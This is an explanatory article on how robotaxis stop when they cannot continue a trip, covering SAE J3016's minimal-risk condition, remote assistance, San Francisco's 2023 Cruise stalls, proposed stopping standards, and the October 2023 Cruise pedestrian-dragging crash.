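# Robotaxi stalls and pull-over maneuvers that harmed or obstructed others

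## What a robotaxi does when it cannot continue its trip

A robotaxi is a car for hire with no human driver inside. Its automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. When the system cannot continue a trip, it stops the car where it is or at the side of the road. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal-risk condition. In San Francisco in 2023, this safety measure itself caused harm. One car moved when it should have stayed where it was, others failed to get out of traffic, and some obstructed fire crews.

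### Fallback and the minimal-risk condition

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that publishes voluntary technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives and the technology helps. From level 3 upward, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged: steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road, responding to what is there and planning each maneuver.

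A system at level 3 or 4 works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours and weather for which its maker designed it. For example, Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, proposed a domain in a safety plan for California regulators (Cruise, 2022). Its cars would carry passengers anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour, at up to 35 miles per hour, but not over bridges, through tunnels, or in heavy rain or heavy fog. The fallback is the system's response to a fault that prevents reliable driving, such as a broken sensor, or to conditions outside the domain, such as heavy fog that arrives during a trip.

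Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation differ in who must respond when the system cannot continue the trip. At level 3, the system alerts a "fallback-ready user", typically someone in the driver's seat, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over, either to drive on or to stop the car. At level 4, the system must handle this itself, and the people on board are passengers with no duty to respond. A car that can park itself on a free shoulder but needs a human where there is no shoulder is still level 3.

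Robotaxis are level 4, which means that their manufacturers designed them to stop themselves without human help. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests can conclusively verify it, so the level does not measure how well a car stops itself.

SAE International defines the minimal-risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle after the fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". In one of the definition's two examples, a level 4 system built for freeways has a failure and moves the vehicle out of the active lanes before stopping. In the other, the main electrical supply fails and the system uses backup power to reach a minimal-risk condition. A neighboring entry gives an example closer to a robotaxi, in which a driverless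 vehicle in a city center develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

Many city streets have no shoulder, and the standard allows a vehicle to stop within its current path, so a robotaxi standing in a live traffic lane can satisfy the definition. Despite the name "minimal risk condition", the definition does not require the lowest possible risk. The British standards body BSI used stronger wording in January 2020, when it defined the term as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June of that year it had changed this to reducing the risk, and BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) still uses that wording. Critics dispute whether a stop of this kind is safe enough.

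### The options, from limping on to driving home

A robotaxi that cannot continue its trip has roughly four options. Cruise told regulators that the maneuver depended on how much the car could still do and how urgent the problem was.

A robotaxi can keep driving with reduced capability, which engineers call limp-home mode. In SAE International's example, a faulty brake pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic, and the system corrects the steering and keeps driving until it can reach a minimal-risk condition. This gives the car time to find a better place to stop. Its sensors must still cover the road ahead, and it must correctly diagnose what has failed. A map helps it reach a quieter street. A communications link is useful, but essential only if the software needs advice. The passengers and everyone the car passes bear the risk that the fault is worse than the software estimated.

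To stop in its lane, a robotaxi needs only brakes, enough steering to hold its path and some knowledge of the space directly ahead. It doesn't need a map or a communication link, so stopping in the lane is the natural choice when many systems have failed. BSI gives the example of a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. An immediate halt might be right because the shuttle would otherwise have to drive with impaired sensing. If the automated driving system itself fails completely, the vehicle may have a separate function that stops it in place. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count the result as a minimal-risk condition, although the stopped car blocks traffic behind it in the same way.

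The risk of a stop in the lane falls largely on other people, including drivers who must brake or swerve, cyclists who must move out into traffic, bus passengers, and ambulance crews, and it depends a great deal on where the car stops. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), a filing to the federal government, counts 431 reported incidents with driverless Cruise cars by mid-August 2023, most of them unexpected stops in bad places. Where the location was known, over a quarter were in intersections or crosswalks and more than three quarters were on streets with public transit. Cars often stopped diagonally across more than one lane. Because these are complaints, and busy streets have more witnesses to make them, the shares probably overstate how strongly the stops clustered there, but they do show who was nearby when a car stopped.

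A pull-over maneuver moves the car out of the lane, which helps the traffic behind it. The system has to find a free space, track cyclists coming up alongside and pedestrians near the curb, and identify stretches of curb where it should not stop. Cruise planned for its cars to pull over at the nearest available safe location, avoid spots in front of fire stations and ambulance loading areas, and in most cases clear an intersection before stopping. The maneuver can endanger anyone between the car and the curb, and anyone the sensors no longer detect, such as the pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged while pulling over on October 2, 2023.

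Finally, the car can drive back to a depot. SAE International allows this as one way to reach a minimal-risk condition, and it leaves no obstacle in the street. But nearly everything must still work, including sensors and maps good enough for a whole route and, in practice, contact with the fleet operator. It also exposes people along the route to an impaired car for longer. This option suits mild faults or bad weather that is still some way off. In its 2022 plan, Cruise listed only the pull-over and the controlled stop in the lane, and promised to expand the range of maneuvers.

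Better stopping places generally require more of the car, and a fallback often begins just after the car has lost some of its abilities. This is the main engineering defense of stopping in the lane, and it is a good one when a sensor has broken. It is weaker when the car is in working order but its software cannot interpret the scene, because the car can still drive if someone interprets the scene for it. On August 5, 2023, for example, two Cruise cars blocked a San Francisco corner after encountering construction cones. According to the City and County of San Francisco, Cruise did not class such episodes as minimal-risk conditions.

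### Remote assistance and field staff

When a robotaxi meets a situation it cannot manage, a person at a distance can give it information or advice. This is called remote assistance, and the automated driving system still does all the steering and braking. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If the worker steered or braked the car in real time, that would be remote driving.

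Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how cars get remote help at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car sends a remote human agent a question, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. The agent can watch live and recorded video from the exterior cameras and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then answer the question, indicate a lane or propose a path. The car's software checks the proposal against its own sensor data and may reject it. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

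Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that none of them watches a particular car continuously. The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds to American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, but the agent also needs time to look at the scene and think. The staffing ratio works only as long as the cars do not all need help at once.

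Companies differ on what happens when remote advice is not enough. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked several of them about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck performs a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour, so that a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to retrieve it. Waymo had built a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. Waymo's cars also send confirmation requests, which are questions about something the car has already planned to do and the software could confidently proceed with unanswered.

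In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman doubts that advising and driving are so clearly distinct. He argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo awaiting help might be better described as dropping to level 2 for some tens of seconds. SAE International's standard supports the opposite view, because it defines the system as performing the entire driving task even while it receives assistance. But the standard also notes that "driver" may have a different meaning in law, so it cannot settle the legal part of Koopman's argument.

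When neither software nor remote advice gets the car moving, the company has to send people to it. Cruise sent teams of two, who could help passengers, exchange details after a collision, deal with police and firefighters, and retrieve the car or have it towed. Waymo has a roadside crew for the same job. Crews need time to reach the car, and San Francisco described early Cruise stalls that lasted from minutes to hours. Sometimes the police move the car first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that an officer had to get in and drive a Waymo out of the way. This requires a steering wheel, and San Francisco warned that the Origin, a robotaxi that General Motors planned to build without human controls, would be slower to remove.

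### San Francisco in 2023

By January 2023, Cruise and Waymo were carrying passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel ready to take over. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reported that month that both companies considered their cars ready for wide commercial service, and that city transportation officials had just asked the state to slow the expansion.

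The city had to ask because two state agencies issue the permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may operate on public roads and within what operational design domain, and it can suspend a company whose cars it finds unsafe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers, reviews each company's passenger safety plan and issues a second permit. A company must get the DMV permit first, according to a CPUC press release (CPUC, 2023).

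The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle defects and recalls at the federal level, including those involving driving software. In 2022, Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA after a collision in which its car had stopped to make way for another vehicle; the remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency opened an investigation that December into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilized, and closed it in August 2024.

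San Francisco designs its streets, runs the buses and enforces parking and traffic law, but it could not cap the number of robotaxis or keep them off particular streets at rush hour. It could only raise its objections with the CPUC. It told the commission of 92 unplanned stops that people had reported through 911 calls between late May and December 2022, the "large majority" by Cruise cars. It asked the commission to keep the expanded service out of downtown and peak hours and to let the fleet grow in steps.

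On August 10, 2023, after a six-and-a-half-hour hearing, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco at all hours. One of the three commissioners in favor, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer at Cruise until January 2022 (Oreskovic, *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*, 2023). Both companies could already carry passengers around the city without a safety driver at any time of day, provided the rides were free (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Cruise could also charge at night in part of the city. But fares gave the companies a reason to put many more cars on the road, and the commission set no limit on how many.

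In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's service, the CPUC acknowledged that unplanned stops in unsafe places endanger passengers and other road users and block transit until someone moves the car. But it maintained that the DMV was responsible for judging a car's technical ability to drive safely, that the commission's own 2020 rules did not make permits conditional on past performance, and that the city's reports were anecdotes. It also cited Cruise's record of five collisions and no injuries under its existing permit. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, replied in its challenge to the Waymo approval that the commission had imposed no conditions even though it knew of more than 50 cases in which driverless cars had impeded first responders.

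The commission had a point about the evidence, since the city admitted that it had no systematic data. But the city also knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on these hazards, so it could offer little except anecdotes. The city filed motions to suspend both approvals. On the evening after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled on the narrow streets of North Beach.

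## Deciding what counts as a safe enough stop

SAE International's J3016 notes that a system could weigh the relative risks of driving on, pulling off the road and stopping in place, but it does not rank stopping in a traffic lane below parking on a quiet side street. Engineers who design a fallback therefore have to decide which stops are acceptable and when, and whether to weigh only the risk to passengers or also the risk to people around the car.

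### Attainable and expected conditions

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whose work J3016 cites, proposed a test for such stops in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He would split the minimal-risk condition into two. The "attainable" condition is the state the car can reach given every constraint in its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given only the constraints in the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, which is what a working driving system could achieve with the same car on the same road. A level 4 system that cannot reach the expected condition has failed, even if it reached the attainable one.

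Smith gives three examples. In each, a level 4 car stops in an active traffic lane, turns on its flashers and calls for help.

In the first case, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. The car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, however good its software is, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. In the second case, a blizzard or a crash suddenly blocks a narrow road for everyone. No driving system could do better here either, so the attainable and expected conditions are again the same.

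In the third, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can still drive and the shoulder may be free, but the system can't tell whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, so that is the attainable condition. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because only the driving system prevents it.

Smith wants people to call it a failure when a robotaxi stops in its lane, even though a human driver blinded in a deer strike might do the same. He reasons that engineers can plan for lost sensors and crashed software, but nobody can redesign humans. He doesn't think every such failure deserves blame, since safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail.

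From this he derives a minimum standard. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car is expected to stop outside any active traffic lane unless its surroundings or the condition of the vehicle, apart from its driving system, prevent it. This standard stays the same however poor the driving system is, so it still applies to a car that loses its main power and has no adequate backup. Under the current definition, by contrast, a car with fewer backup components has to meet a lower standard.

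Smith admits that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins. For example, a brake actuator, the part that turns a command into braking force, could belong to either. It may matter whether an ordinary car would have the same part, and the question gets harder when engineers designed the vehicle around automation. SAE International acknowledges that the driving system and the vehicle may share processors and code, but its standard already separates them, so Smith's proposal doesn't require a new distinction.

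A San Francisco street may have no shoulder and no free curb space for several blocks. Smith's exception for the surroundings would then excuse a stop in the lane, but the floor does not specify how far a car must look for a space first. A strict reading would require the car to drive around the neighborhood, while a lenient one would excuse most of the stops that the city complained about. The floor is clearest for a car in working order that stops because its software cannot interpret a scene, as the two Cruise cars did at the construction cones in August 2023. If a competent driver could have taken those cars to the curb, they failed to reach the expected condition.

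### Whether level 4 is circular without a floor

Smith also argues that the levels of automation don't make sense without a minimum standard for the minimal-risk condition, the state a level 4 system must reach without human help. If that condition were whatever state a system could achieve in the circumstances, any system that could reliably stop would be level 4. Level 3 would cease to exist, since even a car that can only brake in its lane when the person in the driver's seat fails to respond would qualify as level 4. Stanford CIS notes that such a car has long been the textbook example of level 3.

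J3016 partly addresses the circularity Smith describes. A car that can park itself only where there is a free shoulder stays at level 3. If the human in a level 3 car ignores the alert and the car stops in its lane, SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy, not a minimal-risk condition. But when a level 4 system stops in the same lane because of a fault, the result may count as a minimal-risk condition. The name of the stop then depends on the car's level, and the level depends on whether the car can reach a minimal-risk condition. The definition is therefore still circular, though more narrowly than Smith describes.

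A defender of J3016 can avoid the contradiction by reading the levels as a division of roles between human and system, which fits the standard's practice of letting manufacturers assign the levels. A car that always stops in its lane and never relies on a human to take over could then be level 4. This reading makes the definition coherent, but a city can no longer infer anything from the label about where the car will stop. Smith's floor is better understood as a new requirement than as a repair to the standard's logic.

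But J3016 is inconsistent on this point. A later passage, about passengers who pull an emergency lever, says the system could either achieve a minimal-risk condition, for example on an adjacent shoulder, or stop in its path. This treats stopping in the path as an alternative to a minimal-risk condition, not a form of it. The passage supports Smith's remark that people often use the term in its stricter sense, even in the standard.

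The dispute affects how to classify a robotaxi that is waiting for advice. Smith returned to the question in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. He did not know what the cars' software does while waiting for remote assistance. If it keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal-risk condition, he considers it level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

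J3016 partly supports this view. For example, it classifies a system that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback as level 3. But Waymo maintains that its remote agents only advise while the software drives, and the standard adds that poor performance does not automatically change a system's level. Under the standard's current wording, Waymo can probably keep the level 4 label no matter how long its cars wait.

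### The case for a flexible definition

Smith accepts that a car that has lost its sensors may be right to stop in its lane. His minimum standard does not require the damaged car to move, but he still expects it to reduce risk as much as it can. The two sides can therefore agree on what the car should do and disagree only about whether to record the stop as a success.

How a stop is recorded affects what companies build. If a stop in the lane after a sensor failure counts as a failure, a company has a reason to add spare sensors facing the curb. But it also has a reason to make its cars pull over in doubtful cases, where stopping in the lane would be wiser. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 did so while pulling over. A minimum standard would need an exception for cases in which moving is the danger. Smith's wording does not clearly contain one, because it excuses a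 car only when something prevents it from leaving the lane.

The safest place to stop also depends on the situation. For a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, BSI suggests moving to the hard shoulder, braking gently and turning on the hazard lights, whereas the damaged city shuttle in its example might do best to stop immediately.

A ranking of stopping places would preserve some of this flexibility. Smith had suggested one years before his 2022 essay. It started with stopping in place, then moved up through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also argues for hierarchies of conditions, so that a system has a suitable stop for each kind of damage. A regulator could then accept that a car stopped in a poor place and still ask why it could not reach a better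 one.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) matches the stop to the situation in more detail. The paper prefers what it calls "park vehicle", in which the car leaves the driving lane and parks. It also lists sample conditions in which "stop-in-path" is the better choice or the only one:

- The car is in stop-and-go traffic and would exhaust its reserve power before it reached the side of the road.
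- An axle breaks, or a part that steers, brakes or drives the car stops obeying commands.
- Several sensors contradict one another, or all fail together, for instance in a swarm of insects.
- A cyberattack gets past the car's defenses, or the backup power fails too.
- A collision has left the car too damaged to move.
- Sudden heavy snow or extreme rain sets in, or a flood or fallen tree blocks the road.

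The paper also covers emergency stops that passengers trigger because of a fire or a threat of violence, but it does not count them as fallbacks.

The insect swarm closely resembles Smith's deer strike, and the paper partly agrees with him. For the swarm, it recommends stopping in the path but calls this a failure mitigation strategy because the driving system is incapacitated. But when sensors merely contradict one another, it accepts the same stop as a minimal-risk condition. Smith would probably count both as failures, since the limitation is in the driving system in both cases.

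The consortium's list gives good reasons for stopping in the lane when a car is badly damaged or the road is impassable. It is much less help with the stalls of 2023, because none of its sample conditions describes an undamaged car on a passable street whose software cannot work out what to do. The paper also acknowledges that the general definition contains no acceptance criteria, and it asks standards bodies to specify when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is. Without such criteria, a company can defend almost any stop in a lane as the best available, and outsiders have little to check that claim against.

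### Whose risk the standards count

The best choice between stopping in the lane and pulling over to the curb depends on what the designer is trying to minimize. J3016 mentions only crash risk, which leaves out the delay to buses and ambulances held up by a stopped car.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen argue that a car that immobilizes itself to avoid a crash can increase the risk to society by impeding emergency vehicles. This is their first example of what is wrong with current safety definitions. If they are right, the "minimal" risk is minimal only for the kind of harm the designer chose to count. They accept that stopping in a lane may be reasonable "in favorable conditions".

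SAE International describes J3016 as a set of definitions that imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of a system's performance. The standard does not treat level 4 as better than level 3, and it warns against calling a system "unsafe" because it misses the definition of a level. By the same reasoning, a stop is not safe merely because it meets the definition of a minimal-risk condition. This weakens any company's appeal to the standard as evidence of safety. It is also an objection to Smith's proposal to put a requirement into a document that its drafters meant to be descriptive, although he allows for this by suggesting that the requirement could go inside J3016 or outside it.

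Koopman and Widen review three other standards that could supply what J3016 leaves out. ISO 26262 deals with failures of electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 with systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, and UL 4600 with the overall safety of autonomous vehicles. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, has also written a regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, summarizes the draft guidance for that regulation in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

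| Document | What it counts or requires | Whether it covers obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 (2021) | Risk of a crash | No |
| BSI definition (2023) | Risk of a collision "or other loss" | Perhaps, depending on what "other loss" means |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Physical harm to people from a malfunction | Only if a malfunction causes it and it leads to injury |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Physical harm to people from gaps in the specification or technical limits | Only if it leads to injury |
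| UL 4600 | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment | Not by name |
| UN regulation (2026) | When a car must reach the stopped condition, not where | In a separate clause on disruption to traffic |

ISO 26262 fits the problem least well. It defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior, and malfunctioning as a departure from what the designers intended, so a robotaxi that stops across two lanes as designed has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 closes this gap by covering hazards that arise from an inadequate design, but it keeps the same definition of harm. Under that definition, a delayed ambulance would count only if the delay injured its patient, and a delayed bus would not count.

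In March 2022, BSI changed its definition of the stopped condition from the risk of "a crash" to the risk of "a collision or other loss". This is the broadest definition of the stopped condition itself, and it would seem to cover a patient's death caused by a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. But the definition does not specify which losses it includes, so a company could read it as covering little more than damage to the car.

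UL 4600 has a longer list of losses and strongly recommends adding up a vehicle's risks instead of judging each hazard alone. However, it lets the developer define "safe" in its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Koopman and Widen expect companies that aim only at compliance to read any definition in the way that costs them least. They would therefore add "negative societal externalities", or harms to the public rather than to the company or its passengers, to the list of losses. They would also count patterns of losses, so that many minor obstructions could matter together.

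If the definition is broad enough to count every blocked lane as a safety loss, a designer needs some way to compare a three-minute delay for a bus with a small chance of hitting a cyclist. Koopman and Widen let developers give some losses very low severity, but developers must still decide how much weight each loss gets. Their more practical suggestion is to set fixed limits on behavior. A robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. A regulator can check rules like these without deciding how to weigh a bus delay against the risk of a collision.

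None of these documents supplies Smith's floor. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), the first part of a separate standard for minimal-risk maneuvers, details only a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It can help a company make a car stop well in traffic, but not decide whether the car should have stopped there.

The UN regulation also doesn't specify where the car should stop. Under the draft guidance, the car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the separate clause covers unreasonable disruption to traffic, so it could in principle apply to a badly placed stop. But a car might then satisfy the rule on stopping while breaking the one on disruption, and the designer would have no way to know which takes priority. The guidance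 cannot settle this because it is not allowed to create new obligations.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a paper in which SAE pointed out a related gap in the draft regulation that April. The draft required companies to report when a car failed to reach the stopped condition when it needed to, but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place. It also did not define an unsafe place.

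### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

UN Regulation No. 185 no longer uses the word "minimal" and calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". One of the last amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". WP.29's members adopted the regulation in June 2026, together with a parallel global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The guidance and interpretation document was still a draft that summer and was due before a UN working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

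J3016 may also change its term. In December 2025 Smith, who had spent four years pushing for a minimum level of safety, wrote that the term "may soon change to mitigated risk condition" and called this unfortunate. SAE International and ISO, the international standards body that publishes a twin of J3016, began work on a new edition in August 2023. ISO's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as the published one in July 2026, and in September BSI's catalogue described it as current but under review. "Minimal risk condition" is therefore still the official term in J3016, and the change has only been reported as part of a draft.

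The new name would be more accurate because the current definition does not require the lowest possible risk. It would also address part of Koopman and Widen's complaint, because a company could no longer imply that its car had found the least risky option for everyone.

But the old name at least implied that a car should look for the best stop available, and critics could hold companies to that. Almost any stop, even one in the middle of an intersection, mitigates some risk compared with continuing to drive blind. If the revised J3016 changes the name without setting a minimum standard for stops, a robotaxi that blocks a street will fit the term more easily than before.

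## How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in downtown San Francisco hit a pedestrian, ran over her and stopped in its lane. Stopping there could have counted as a minimal-risk condition under SAE International's definition. But the car almost immediately began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise's side commissioned and Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, examined what Cruise had told regulators about the crash. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and they did not assess the safety of the cars. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, analyzed the technical causes. Its engineers inspected the car and reviewed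 its recordings frame by frame, but they relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. The public copy of their analysis is heavily redacted, particularly where it explains how the software chose its response to a collision.

Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports into one timeline and recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the most favorable light possible. The times and speeds come mostly from the car's own recordings and leave little room for interpretation, but Exponent's opinions about what a human driver could have done call for more caution. Its criticisms of the car deserve extra weight because they went against its client's interest.

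### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light on 5th Street at Market Street, in the right of two southbound lanes. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was waiting in the left lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove across Market Street toward an empty crosswalk on the far side.

About a second later, a pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car's sensors had been tracking her for half a minute. She crossed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because traffic was coming the other way. She seemed to be waving or signaling to that traffic and did not appear to look toward the Nissan.

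The Nissan hit her without braking. She was on its hood and then its roof for 1.7 seconds while it swerved left across the center line and back to the right. She then fell into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. According to Quinn Emanuel, police cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and found the driver "most at fault".

The table counts time from when the Cruise car hit her. The figures are Exponent's, except for the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's graphs.

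| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
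| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves forward again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its software registers a fault and starts a second stop | Not stated |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

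The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian for seven seconds at an average of about 2 mph.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. It requested braking about half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It accepted that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

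Dan Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, found the half-second delay surprising, but a former industry executive he consulted did not. Luu also found that better tires and brakes would have changed little, because a car fitted with them still took about 0.8 seconds to stop from 19.1 mph.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimated that drivers need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

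These figures don't fully support the conclusion. To avoid hitting her, a driver only had to start braking in time, not finish within 2.9 seconds, because a car covers less ground once it slows down. Exponent's own cutoff for starting to brake was 0.78 seconds before the impact. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted in 2.0 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough with brakes like the Cruise car's. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her, but would still have started braking before the Cruise car did.

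Exponent's argument is stronger for drivers who missed the first collision, perhaps because of glare or the pillar beside the windshield. They would have had to react after the pedestrian landed in front of them, and no driver could have done so in time.

A second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), argues that the car had several earlier chances. The first came when the pedestrian crossed its lane. The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent there, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Koopman says this acceleration appears inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down.

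The law does not clearly require a car to slow for someone who will be out of its way, because it tells drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. But a cautious driver might well have held back, because the pedestrian was crossing against the signal and oncoming traffic was about to block her path.

Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, as she stood in its lane, the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for both of them that were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would cross its own. Exponent found that it "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the two, and listed the failure to anticipate her return to the Cruise car's lane as a contributing factor.

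The software also estimated she was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, but the public copy of the analysis omits her direction. Koopman suggests she may have turned back toward the curb she came from, which would have taken her across the Cruise car's lane again. If he is right, the Cruise car had a reason to slow down even without the Nissan.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car kept its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated. In messages that Luu reproduces from the Quinn Emanuel report, two Cruise employees agreed that regulators were asking "insane hypotheticals" when they raised the possibility of braking for someone else's collision. Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a collision to throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

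The Cruise car could hardly have avoided the pedestrian by reacting only once she was in its lane. If it had slowed for the collision a few feet away, it might have avoided her, or at least would have hit her at a lower speed. This doesn't make Cruise responsible for the Nissan's part, but it weakens the company's position that the impact was simply bad luck.

### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had signaled that morning that its right front camera needed recalibration, and technicians had cleaned its sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon. The failure therefore lay in what the system could perceive and how its designers had programmed it to respond.

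The trouble began within a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, when the Cruise car's software could classify and track her only intermittently. It last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. After that, it detected an unknown object and registered that something occupied the space ahead.

That was enough to make the car brake, because Cruise's collision software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person. Koopman counts this as something that went right. Exponent does not consider the failure to recognize her as a pedestrian a cause of the dragging, because the car would have followed the same rules if it had identified her correctly. The car's damaging error was to misjudge where she was.

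The software used lidar tracking data from just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been in a collision. At such close range, the lidar sensors could barely detect the pedestrian. According to Exponent, only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, so it recorded a side impact.

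The type of impact determined what the car did next. Cruise's software estimated how serious a collision was from the kind of object, the part of the car involved and other factors that the public copy omits. For a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop. For this supposed side impact, the software triggered a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves into the lane nearest the curb before stopping.

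The car was already in that lane, and to its right was only a bike lane, separated from traffic by flexible posts. Its location met Cruise's own criteria, so it did not need to move. But its digital map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes this as an error about the car's own location.

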